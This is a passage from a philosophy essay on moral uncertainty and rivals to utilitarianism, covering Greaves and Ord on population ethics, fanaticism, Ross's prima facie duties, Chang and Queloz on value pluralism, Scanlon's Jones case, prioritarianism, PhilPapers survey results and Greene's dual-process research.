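which is true once the population reaches 297. If she thinks a unit of average welfare is worth a million units of total welfare, the population has to reach about 297 million. Whatever fixed exchange rate she chooses, some population is large enough.

The total view also outweighs the view that only existing people count when we choose between a small benefit now and a large future. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, or 70 trillion future people. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare. On the total view, this precaution gains the equivalent of 700 million lives and loses the equivalent of 7 million. If only existing people count, it just loses the 7 million.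 The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the other view, so the agent should take the precaution if her credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of her credence in the other.

The ratio is 100 million to one in their example about settling other planets. They suppose present people would accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century in order to start 100,000 settlements. Each would last 200,000 years and have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life.

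The view that dominates may be a critical-level view rather than the total view itself. On critical-level views, adding a person improves the world only if their welfare is above some level, usually a positive one. Someone with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a view with a critical level of 10 should act as if she had 50 percent credence in a view with a critical level of 2. If future people would have welfare below 2, she should count creating them as bad, and as worse the more of them there would be.

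A view that counts only suffering is not on Greaves and Ord's list, but it would also be hard to outweigh. Suppose each future life contains 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain. Each life then makes the world better by 6 on the total view and worse by 4 if only suffering counts. Both amounts grow in proportion to the population, so a larger population doesn't give the total view more relative weight. Which view prevails depends on the agent's credences and her exchange rate between the two views.

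These calculations about extinction and space settlement also assume that the competing theories agree on how much it matters to improve an existing person's life. Greaves and Ord find that it is much harder for one theory to dominate if we instead rescale the theories to give them equal influence. Under some versions of this method, one theory can still dominate when populations are large enough, but Greaves and Ord leave open whether realistic populations are that large.

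The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. An agent who maximizes expected value must rank populations in nearly the same way, even if her credence in the total view is tiny. The main difference is that people in the larger population have to live slightly above her averaged critical level. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that some readers will see this result as a reason to reject maximizing expected value.

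Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's Mugging, a case by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger claims to have secret powers and offers you any finite reward you name for your wallet. However little you trust him, you can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has positive expected value. But people who refuse the mugger usually still insure their homes against unlikely disasters. Greaves and Ord think that preventing extinction is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the total view or a critical-level view. They would look for a modest change to expected value theory that affects only tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. They don't consider it unreasonable to reject the approach altogether, but they think anyone who does needs an alternative.

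### When other theories take over

Total utilitarianism isn't the only theory that can dominate because of its stakes. If value grew with the square of the population, a large enough population would make the total view's stakes look small too. A prohibition can dominate without any large population. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0. But he has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is never permissible, whatever the consequences. If we represent this as an infinitely bad score, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is

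$$0.99 \times 9.99 + 0.01 \times (-\infty) = -\infty.$$

Doug must therefore let the ten people die, however small his credence in the prohibition, provided it is above zero. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this problem fanaticism. In practice the problem is worse than this case suggests, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Both options then have an expected score of minus infinity. If he also has some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, the scores are undefined.

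They reply that ordinary decisions raise the same problem, since nobody should be completely certain that churchgoing doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven. They admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution, but suggest that we might treat absolute prohibitions as only ranking options, without measuring how much worse a lie is than a death. We could then score each option by how many others it beats, which keeps the prohibition from outweighing everything else.

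Excluding infinite scores doesn't solve the problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers a theory that permits lying only when the benefit is as great as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If this theory and utilitarianism agree about the value of saving a life, an agent with 0.0001 percent credence in the theory shouldn't lie even to save billions. Ignoring very small credences would help, but on some readings Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute prohibitions, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be overconfident to give such views almost no credence. It is hard to find a cutoff that excludes Kant's view but keeps the total view.

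Theories on which certain goods can't be compared raise a different problem. Suppose an agent is 99.99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01 percent credence in a theory on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. Since the second theory doesn't rank these options, we could assign them any scores under it, such as a trillion for curing the headache and 1 for saving the lives. With those scores she should cure the headache, and with others she should save the lives, so she has no answer. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord avoid this by using variance normalization to limit the spread of the invented scores.

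This solution creates a problem for anyone hoping to reach utilitarian conclusions. If we limit a theory's influence by rescaling it, we have to explain why we shouldn't do the same to the total view. Ana can let high stakes count in full, in which case Kantianism may outweigh utilitarianism, or she can limit them, in which case large populations may no longer determine what she should do.

### Following a favorite, voting and bargaining

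Ana could avoid comparing theories by following the one she finds most likely. If she gives utilitarianism 10 percent credence, it would influence her only if every rival were less likely. Whether that is so depends on how finely she divides the rivals. Suppose she has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, but doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the worse off should get. If she divides the 98 percent equally among 98 possible weightings, each gets 1 percent, and she would follow utilitarianism despite being almost certain that it is false. Utilitarianism has the advantage here because it has no weighting to choose, but it would lose that advantage if Ana also divided it into versions with different theories of welfare.

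She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. This rule doesn't depend on how she counts theories, but it can go badly over a series of choices. Suppose she has equal credence in three theories and receives three offers. Accepting each offer is better than refusing it by 1 according to two of the theories and worse by 3 according to the other, which is a different theory each time. Every offer is probably worth accepting, so she accepts all three. But she has then gained 1 twice and lost 3 once on each theory, so she would have done better to refuse them all.

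In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several methods that avoid comparing value across theories can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory she has any credence in. These methods include variance normalization and the favorite-theory approach, which he had previously defended.

Bostrom suggested a moral parliament, an idea he developed with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If a simple majority always won, delegates with 90 percent of the seats could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore asked them to bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes would actually win. Suppose Ana's parliament faces nine ordinary choices and one that affects the whole future,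 and that the delegates disagree about all ten. Each group measures what it would gain by getting its way on its own scale:

| Delegates | Each ordinary choice | The large choice | Expected total without a deal | Total with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (90%) | 10 | 5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Utilitarian (10%) | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 1,000 |

In the deal, the utilitarians give up all nine ordinary choices for the large one. Both groups do better by their own standards, so they can agree without comparing their units. But if the large choice were worth 20 to the common-sense delegates, they could expect 99 without a deal and would refuse this one. Utilitarians can win large choices in a parliament only if the other delegates care less about those choices than about what they get in return. A delegate who thinks lying is infinitely wrong gets no extra votes for that belief, so the parliament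 is also better protected against fanaticism.

Economists' theories of bargaining use a formula instead of a vote. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured against what that party would get without an agreement. If we multiply all the utilitarian scores by a thousand, every product grows by the same factor and the choice stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Under either formula, the total view gets no advantage merely from using larger numbers.

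However, according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, both solutions amount to putting the theories on a common scale, which depends on all the theories at once, and adding up their scores. The post also notes that if any such method never picks an option that every theory ranks below another, then either a single theory dictates the result or the choice between two options can depend on whether an irrelevant third option is available.

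### Where uncertainty leads

Even if Ana maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she won't always act like a utilitarian. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that someone confident in impartiality should still have some credence that her family matters more than strangers, and almost none in the reverse. Her remaining doubt therefore favors her family. If Ana has 90 percent credence in impartiality and 10 percent in giving her daughter five times a stranger's weight, and strangers matter equally on both views, she should give her daughter $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$ times a stranger's weight.

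By the same reasoning, she should give extra weight to people who are badly off, and some weight to knowledge and beauty even if she is fairly sure that only pleasure is good. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that even a fairly confident hedonist should refuse an experience machine that offers only slightly more pleasure than real life, for the same reason that underlies the "freebie" problem.

Uncertainty also gives suffering more weight than happiness, since some plausible theories treat suffering as more important and none treat it as less important. MacAskill puts its weight at roughly four to ten times that of happiness. This could reverse a utilitarian's judgment about the whole future. If future lives contain three units of pleasure for every unit of pain, the classical formula counts them as good, but if pain has four times the weight, they are bad. MacAskill still suspects that making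 good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things.

If future lives are good enough, Ana should support the precaution against extinction alongside the utilitarian, even if she thinks he is probably wrong about morality, provided that she compares the theories as Greaves and Ord do. The calculation assumes that value keeps growing with the number of people, but not that their welfare consists of pleasure. Someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves can add them up across 70 trillion lives too. If Ana must then choose between filling the galaxy with people in experience machines and filling it with the same number of people who have real friends, the size of the population gives hedonism no advantage, because it multiplies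 the stakes on both views.

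## Pluralism and other systematic rivals

So far Ana has treated utilitarianism's rivals as possibilities to hedge against, but she might reflect for as long as she likes and end up believing one of them. If she could do so without inconsistency or oversight, she would be a counterexample to the convergence claim.

### Ross's list of duties

She might instead settle on the pluralism that W. D. Ross set out in *The Right and the Good* (1930). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), his moral philosophy seemed to suffer from criticism later in the twentieth century, but recent work on moral intuition has revived interest in it.

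Ross argued mainly against Moore's ideal utilitarianism, but his objection also applies to hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that we ought to produce as much good as possible and that only pleasure is good. If the first claim is false, so is the theory, even if only pleasure is good. Ross rejected the first claim because he thought it misdescribes duties such as promise-keeping. He argued that when an ordinary man keeps a promise because he thinks he ought to, he is thinking about having made the promise, not about the total consequences.

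Ross proposed seven kinds of duty, without claiming that the list was complete:

- *Fidelity*: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation.
- *Reparation*: making up for wrongs one has done.
- *Gratitude*: returning services that others have done for one.
- *Justice*: seeing that people are happy in proportion to their merit.
- *Beneficence*: improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
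- *Self-improvement*: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- *Non-maleficence*: not harming others, which Ross considered more binding than helping them.

He called these "prima facie" duties. Each counts in favor of an act and settles what to do if no other moral consideration applies. He compared them to forces. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but the body's actual path depends on all the forces acting on it.

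Ross also systematized some of our duties. He argued that beneficence, self-improvement and justice all fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible. He explained the duty to obey the law as arising from gratitude to one's country, an implicit promise to obey, and the law's good effects. That left five basic duties: to produce good, to avoid harming people, to repair wrongs, to return services and to keep promises. He said he had genuinely tried, and failed, to believe that promises matter only for the good they do.

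In Ross's main example, Ana has promised to do something that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, but by breaking the promise she could produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A utilitarian has to say that she should break it, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference would justify this. Utilitarians usually reply that keeping promises builds trust and breaking them destroys it. Suppose keeping this one adds $x$ units of good through greater trust and breaking it costs $y$. Ross answered that we can raise the other person's gain to $1{,}001 + x + y$. Breaking the promise then does 1 unit more good, and it still seems wrong. He also imagined two dying men, alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody's future trust is at stake, but Ross thought that the promise still binds.

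These cases will not persuade someone who distrusts ordinary judgments. Ross thought that thoughtful people's moral convictions are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of science, and that we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. He thought a theory's fit with these convictions mattered more than its simplicity, so he would have given Ana's considered judgments a high weight.

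### Are Ross's principles too vague?

Sidgwick had already rejected everyday moral rules as too vague and too prone to conflict to be self-evident. He suspected that a rule that needed qualifying might depend on some deeper principle.

Ross can answer the charge that his principles conflict. If Ana lies to her dying father, the act is wrong insofar as it deceives him and right insofar as it spares him pain. She can accept both statements without contradiction because neither is a claim about what she should do overall. Ross claimed self-evidence only for statements of this limited kind. He thought that people can never be certain what they ought to do in a particular case. He held that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude generally weigh heavily, but he gave no other rules for ranking duties and relied on careful judgment instead. He compared this to judging a poem, since there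 is no formula for working out its overall beauty from its good and bad features.

Sidgwick would have found this unsatisfactory. He compared morality to law, and thought a law unreasonable to the extent that people can't tell what it requires. Crisp replies that many good laws leave room for judgment. British law sets an exact voting age, but it defines obscenity by whether a publication tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, which a publisher has to judge for herself. Crisp thinks a moral principle, like a law, can be acceptable if it is reasonably clear. The principle that people should keep their promises, other things being equal, seems clear enough.

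Crisp adds that utilitarians need judgment too. To choose between two desserts, a hedonist has to remember similar ones and estimate which she would enjoy more. Hedonistic utilitarians also have two aims, to increase pleasure and to reduce pain. Crisp suggests that the difference between one principle and several may be significant, but the difference between two and seven seems less so. And if we require Ross to make his principles precise, we should require the same of utilitarians, who will then disagree about what pleasure is and how to add up welfare. Crisp concludes that Sidgwick's tests, applied evenly, don't put utilitarianism ahead of Ross's view.

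The dessert example obscures one difference between the two theories. A hedonist who hesitates over desserts is unsure which she would enjoy more, which is a question of fact, while a follower of Ross may know all the facts and still be unsure how much a promise matters. The comparison with pain is better, because a utilitarian also has to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain, and more facts about people's feelings may not settle that. But once she has chosen a ratio, she can use it in every case, whereas Ross denied that any general rule sets the weights of duties.

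Crisp quotes Rawls, who saw nothing irrational in having several principles and no rule for ranking them. Rawls thought critics could refute such a view only by finding criteria that explain the weights people give their principles after reflection. Utilitarians offer a criterion, but in Ross's example it gives the promise no weight of its own. It therefore replaces people's weights instead of explaining them.

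Ana could therefore accept Ross's view and keep most of her considered judgments. She would have about five principles instead of one, and she could not prove that she had weighed them correctly when she decided what to tell her father.

### Weighing several values

She could make her pluralism more precise by giving each value a fixed weight. Suppose she cares about happiness, $h$, and honesty, $t$, and ranks her options by $V = h + wt$. At her father's bedside she could tell him the truth, change the subject or lie:

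| | Happiness | Honesty | $V$ at $w = 0$ | $V$ at $w = 1$ | $V$ at $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Change the subject | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Lie | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If $w = 3$, she should tell the truth, and if $w = 1$, she should lie. With either weight, every option gets a single number, so she can never prefer the truth to a change of subject, a change of subject to a lie, and a lie to the truth. If she ranks gambles by their expected $V$, she also satisfies the axioms that Harsanyi used. Someone who cares only about happiness uses the same formula with $w = 0$, so two values with a fixed weighting are as consistent as one. She does need an extra number, however, and consistency doesn't determine whether it should be 3 or 4.

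In *All Things Considered*, Ruth Chang (2004) asks what could make one weighting of values correct. Sometimes we just stipulate one, as she would if she decided that her ideal evening was one part higher learning to two parts puerile humor. But members of a hiring committee who disagree about whether a philosopher's originality matters more than her historical sensitivity think that one of them could be mistaken. Chang explains this by treating originality and historical sensitivity as parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which determines how much each counts.

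She thinks most such comparisons depend on a comprehensive value, even if it has no name. For example, two secretaries in 1950 could have weighed condescension, exploitation and lack of respect and agreed that one boss behaved worse than another, before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

Chang rejects the alternative view that values simply interact as forces do. Every force affects a body at least slightly, but some values are irrelevant to some choices. Beauty matters in choosing a fashion model but not in choosing a philosopher, even if the candidates for both are equally beautiful. Something has to determine which values count, and she thinks a comprehensive value does this and also sets their weights.

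Perhaps honesty and kindness are both parts of being a good daughter. If so, Ana could bring them under a broader value without reducing either to pleasure. A critic might say that "being a good daughter" is only a label for whatever weights she already prefers. Chang replies that people can agree that a broader value is at stake and still disagree about the weights, so the value must be more than a list of weights. But she admits that she can't explain what holds such a value together. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where each piece goes. Ana can't see what unifies the value, so Chang's theory may explain how one weighting could be correct without helping her find it.

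Chang also challenges Sidgwick's dualism. She says he gave no argument that self-interest and morality can't be weighed against each other, and it merely struck him that way. Taking both into account, it seems better to save a drowning baby than to keep one's expensive shoes dry. But she doesn't think all values are comparable. Nobody would know how to begin judging which is best, all things considered, out of the usefulness of a corkscrew, the beauty of an equation and the taste of sea urchin sushi.

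Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if nobody can correctly rank them. People often confuse these. Ana can be sure that a lifelong friendship matters more than a pleasant lunch without a common unit for measuring them. But suppose a career in philosophy seems neither better nor worse for her than one in consulting. The two probably aren't exactly equal, because a slightly higher salary in consulting wouldn't make it the better option. Chang describes such options as "on a par".

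### Does the moral truth have to fit together?

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that values may never fit into a single system. He is responding to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested that all truths are connected in a fairly simple web. If so, a language model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz thinks this may work for subjects like geography but doubts it works for ethics.

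He calls a body of truths systematic if they are consistent and we can infer some of them from others. Suppose a three-by-three grid contains a single X. If you know that the X isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. But Ana can't infer how much mercy matters from the fact that honesty and equality matter.

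Conflicts in ethics also differ from conflicts about facts. If one map puts Prague east of Paris and another puts it west, one of them is wrong. But if Ana believes that honesty requires her to tell her father the truth and that kindness requires her to lie, Queloz thinks she could be right about both. If she tells him the truth, she doesn't conclude that kindness was irrelevant, and she may regret the pain she causes. Ross had noticed that people who rightly break a promise feel compunction and think they owe the other person something. Queloz adds that our values come from many traditions, mixed haphazardly over time, so it would be surprising if they formed a neat system.

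Regret is weaker evidence for pluralism than Queloz suggests. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients who need it will regret losing the second patient, although she was comparing two losses of the same kind. Her regret may show that one person can't replace another, but it doesn't show that she has more than one value. The argument from history assumes that human traditions produced the moral truth. A realist like Sidgwick could say that they produced only our beliefs about it.

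Utilitarians also object that unresolved conflicts leave people without guidance. The psychologist Joshua Greene defends utilitarianism partly because it gives people a common currency for weighing their values. Queloz answers that someone can have good reasons to put one value first in a particular case without a common currency. When those reasons don't settle the choice, as may happen when someone is choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, she can still ask which considerations matter more to *her*. Two people with the same information could then reasonably choose differently, and further reflection wouldn't lead them to agree.

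This answer is more convincing for careers than for medicine. If a doctor gives the only dose to one patient because his case mattered more to her, the other patient can reasonably ask for a better explanation. Utilitarians can always offer one in principle, though they may not know enough to work it out. But our need for an answer doesn't make the utilitarian's answer correct, since an egoist can give an equally definite one.

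### Parfit's convergence

Other rivals settle conflicts by a principle instead of case-by-case judgment. In *On What Matters*, Parfit tried to show that three of them agree, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. His revised Kantian principle is that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He argued that everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best, and that nobody's personal reasons against them are decisive. So everyone could rationally choose these principles, and he thought they were the only ones. They are also the principles that rule consequentialists recommend, and he argued that they are the only principles nobody could reasonably reject, which is Scanlon's test of right and wrong.

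Parfit's "Triple Theory", as Schultz calls it, leaves out act utilitarianism because it tests principles that everyone would accept rather than individual acts. If everyone accepted that surgeons may secretly kill one patient to save five, patients would be afraid to go to hospital. The best principles could therefore forbid the killing even in the rare case where it would do more good. The theory also doesn't specify what makes things go best, so someone could accept it and still deny that only pleasure is good or that we should maximize total welfare.

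Parfit also revised the theories before arguing that they agree, which makes the agreement less impressive. Kant thought that lying was always wrong, but the revised Kantian principle doesn't imply this. Scanlon allowed only objections that individuals could make on their own behalf, and Parfit urged him to drop this restriction. Scanlon did not accept that their theories coincided. If the revised theories do agree, Ana could have a fairly simple theory that matches common sense about the surgeon. She would have to follow its principles even when she was certain that an exception would do more good, the requirement that act utilitarians find hardest to accept.

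### Jones and the World Cup

Scanlon's restriction matters because it prevents small harms to many people from adding up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. The match will end in an hour, and his hand won't get worse if we wait.

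In an example of Scanlon's, Jones is trapped and getting electric shocks, and freeing him before a televised match ends in an hour would interrupt the broadcast. If the hour of shocks would reduce Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption would reduce each viewer's by 1, a utilitarian has to make him wait once there are more than 1,000 viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. No viewer suffers the whole audience's disappointment, so nobody has an objection as strong as his.

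Most people agree with Scanlon about Jones. A utilitarian can answer that we are bad at imagining millions of small losses, just as we are bad at imagining the oyster's 77,000 years. She can also point out that if stations broadcast enough matches, an engineer will eventually have a terrible accident, yet hardly anyone thinks they should stop broadcasting. Scanlon could reply that running a small risk with proper precautions is different from leaving a man in agony when we could free him. That seems right, but the utilitarian can still ask why viewers' pleasure counts for so much less once the accident has happened.

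Comparing people's objections one pair at a time has its own cost. If we could save one person from a harm of 100 or a million people from a harm of 99 each, the one person would have the strongest objection. Scanlon let numbers break ties between equally serious harms, and considered whether they might also count when the smaller harms are still serious enough. Suppose we add up harms only when each is at least half as bad as the harm on the other side:

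- Three harms of 50 outweigh one harm of 100, because they total 150.
- Seven harms of 25 outweigh three harms of 50, because they total 175.
- One harm of 100 outweighs seven harms of 25, because 25 is less than half of 100.

This rule ranks the three groups in a circle and so violates Harsanyi's ordering axiom. Ana can refuse to add up any unequal harms, in which case she must abandon the million people. She can add them all up and leave Jones where he is. Or she can use a rule like this one and accept that she may have no consistent ranking when all three groups need help.

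### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians keep adding, so they avoid such circles. They rank outcomes by

$$W = f(w_1) + \dots + f(w_n),$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s welfare and $f$ is a curve that rises more slowly as welfare increases. The square root is one example. Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 9 and 4, and we reduce the first person's to 4. Someone who values equality has to say that this is better in at least one way, although it helps nobody. A prioritarian can say that it isn't better in any way.

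A hedonist can adopt a similar view about pain. Hurka describes a version of hedonism that gives disproportionate weight to the most intense pains. This can reverse Ana's choice between sparing one person a pain of 10 and sparing two people a pain of 6 each. By the ordinary total, she should spare the two, but if she squares each pain before adding, she should spare the one, because 100 is more than 72. She could hold this view and still be an impartial hedonist. The view isn't quite the same as giving priority to the worse off, since the person with the worst pain today may have had a wonderful life.

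Neither view justifies saving Jones if there are enough viewers. If a prioritarian counts his loss ten times over, the threshold for leaving him there only rises from 1,000 viewers to 10,000.

Prioritarianism also leads to odd results when only one person's welfare is at stake. Suppose we can give a stranger 10 units of welfare for certain, or toss a coin that gives him 36 or nothing. If we measure how good a gamble is for him by his expected (average) welfare, the toss is better for him, by 18 to 10. But a prioritarian who takes the square root of each possible result and averages them gets 3 for the toss and about 3.2 for the certain 10. She therefore has to choose the certain 10, even though the toss is better for him and nobody else is affected. She can avoid this by applying the square root to his expected welfare instead, but then she may favor someone for having had poor prospects,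 even if he ends up better off than everyone else.

Her theory still has a single principle, but she has to choose a curve for $f$. If $f$ is the square root, raising a badly off person from 1 to 4 is as valuable as raising a better-off person from 16 to 25, since each adds 1. If $f$ is the logarithm, the first is about three times as valuable. Utilitarians use a straight line, so they don't have to decide how quickly the value of a gain falls as people become better off. Ana may like that simplicity, but she can't use a straight line if she believes the worse off should have priority.

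## What people who reflect on ethics come to believe

Utilitarianism, prioritarianism and Ross's pluralism can all be consistent, so we can't infer from consistency alone which of them reflective people choose. Professional philosophers have spent years comparing such theories, so their views are some evidence of what reflection leads people to believe.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has surveyed philosophers twice, in 2009 and 2020. The 2009 survey targeted 1,974 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 (47 percent) responded (Bourget and Chalmers, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*). For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, nearly all of whom worked in English-speaking countries or published in English, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

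In 2020, 37 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a good character is. Another 32 percent favored deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and 31 percent favored consequentialism. Respondents could choose more than one theory. Counting only respondents who chose exactly one, virtue ethics had 25 percent, consequentialism 21 percent and deontology 20 percent.

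Many consequentialists aren't hedonists. When the survey asked what well-being consists of, 53 percent favored an "objective list" of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 19 percent chose getting what one wants, and only 13 percent chose hedonism or a similar theory on which only experiences matter. So at most about one in eight of those who answered could be hedonic utilitarians, and the share is that high only if everyone in the 13 percent is also a utilitarian.

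Only 13 percent said they would enter an experience machine, and 77 percent said they wouldn't. The question about well-being is better evidence, because even a hedonist might stay out of the machine to help other people.

Philosophers who specialize in ethics are no closer to utilitarianism than other philosophers. Excluding people who gave some other answer, 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics favored deontology, compared with 37 percent of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference for consequentialism. The specialists were also slightly less willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five people (24 percent against 29 percent), and specialists in value theory were slightly less willing to enter the experience machine (13 percent against 16 percent).

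People who reflect on ethics do move in a utilitarian direction on animals. Among specialists in applied ethics, 41 percent thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, compared with 55 percent of other philosophers. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, and also found that the ethicists had somewhat stricter views on some issues. A utilitarian can cite this as a case where reflection has widened people's concern, but people can also object to eating meat because they think animals have rights, and many of the applied ethicists may be deontologists.

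### Eleven more years of reflection

Comparing philosophers with each other can't show whether reflection changed anyone's mind. It is more informative to follow the same people over time. Bourget and Chalmers did this for respondents who took part in both surveys, and also compared the 2009 departments with 100 similar ones in 2020:

| Sole answer chosen | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
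|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Anything else | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Among the people who answered twice, support for consequentialism fell by almost six points and support for virtue ethics rose by nearly three. Some of the fall may be due to the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several theories at once, because the table counts such answers under "anything else". But this should have reduced support for virtue ethics too. These results give no sign that reflection leads people towards consequentialism. They don't establish that it leads people away either, because the change is modest and these people chose to answer both times.

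### Does careful reasoning favor utilitarian answers?

Joshua Greene's research examines how people come to their moral beliefs, which surveys don't record. He thinks we make moral judgments in two ways. Quick emotional reactions typically support deontological judgments, while slower, deliberate reasoning typically supports utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a man off a footbridge alarms most people. Pulling a lever to divert a trolley towards him alarms them less or not at all, so they count the lives and pull it.

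This is a claim about psychology, and Greene needs more to defend utilitarianism. His argument is roughly:

1. Emotional reactions are reliable only for problems that evolution, culture or our own experience has prepared us for.
2. Many modern moral problems are unfamiliar in this sense.
3. So we should rely more on deliberate reasoning when we face them.
4. Deliberate reasoning favors utilitarian judgments.

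He adds that our emotional reactions respond to things that don't matter morally, such as whether we kill someone with our hands or with a machine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman provide some support for this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields to rate acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Each act killed one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. On average, people rated pushing someone in front of the boxcar at 5.3, dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor at 4.5, and diverting it towards someone at 3.7.

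The trapdoor and the push both use the victim's body to stop the boxcar, and differ mainly in physical contact, so contact seems to explain about half of the gap between pushing and diverting. Greene can dismiss that half as a bias. The other half fits the old idea that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, and he needs a separate argument against that idea.

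His fourth premise depends on experiments that try to make people reason more or less. In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave people a distracting task while they considered dilemmas, and this slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other ones. In 2011, Suter and Hertwig found that time pressure made utilitarian answers less common. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection by having some people solve math problems with tempting wrong answers before the dilemmas. These people gave more utilitarian answers.

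Later results are less favorable. FORRT's database entry *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two failed attempts to replicate the 2012 study. Researchers have also had trouble replicating the effects of distraction and time pressure. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their answers made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm, but no more sensitive to consequences.

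Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results point the same way, although they weren't testing Greene's theory. They told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others and judged pushing and dropping the victim to be worse.

Greene may also be confusing utilitarian judgments with counterintuitive ones. Most people find it obvious that we should lie to a murderer to save a friend, and utilitarians agree. Someone who refuses to lie because he accepts Kant's arguments has to reason his way past a strong feeling to a deontological answer. In most trolley experiments the utilitarian answer is the counterintuitive one, so these experiments can't show whether effort leads people towards utilitarianism or just away from their first reaction.

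### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

Even if reflection did make people more willing to push the man, it might not make them more utilitarian. Imagine one person who would push him without much hesitation but has never given a dollar to a stranger, and another who would never push him but gives away half her income. A trolley experiment would classify the first as the utilitarian, although the second is much closer to counting everyone's welfare equally.

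Guy Kahane and his colleagues found that people like the first neighbor are not unusual. In four studies published in 2015, people who more often approved of sacrificing one person to save several were also more tolerant of unethical business practices, had more psychopathic traits, and were more sympathetic to rational egoism. They gave less money to charity when the researchers offered them the chance, and identified less with humanity as a whole. Their answers to these dilemmas did not predict whether they thought people should make sacrifices for distant strangers.

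In 2018, Kahane and colleagues proposed that utilitarian thinking has two dimensions. They called one "instrumental harm", the willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and the other "impartial beneficence", an equal concern for everyone's welfare. They measured both by asking people how much they agreed with nine statements. One was that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another was that we are morally required to give up a leg if this is the only way to save someone else's life.

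Among ordinary people, scores on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were almost unrelated. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathetic and more religious. Those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to be less empathetic.

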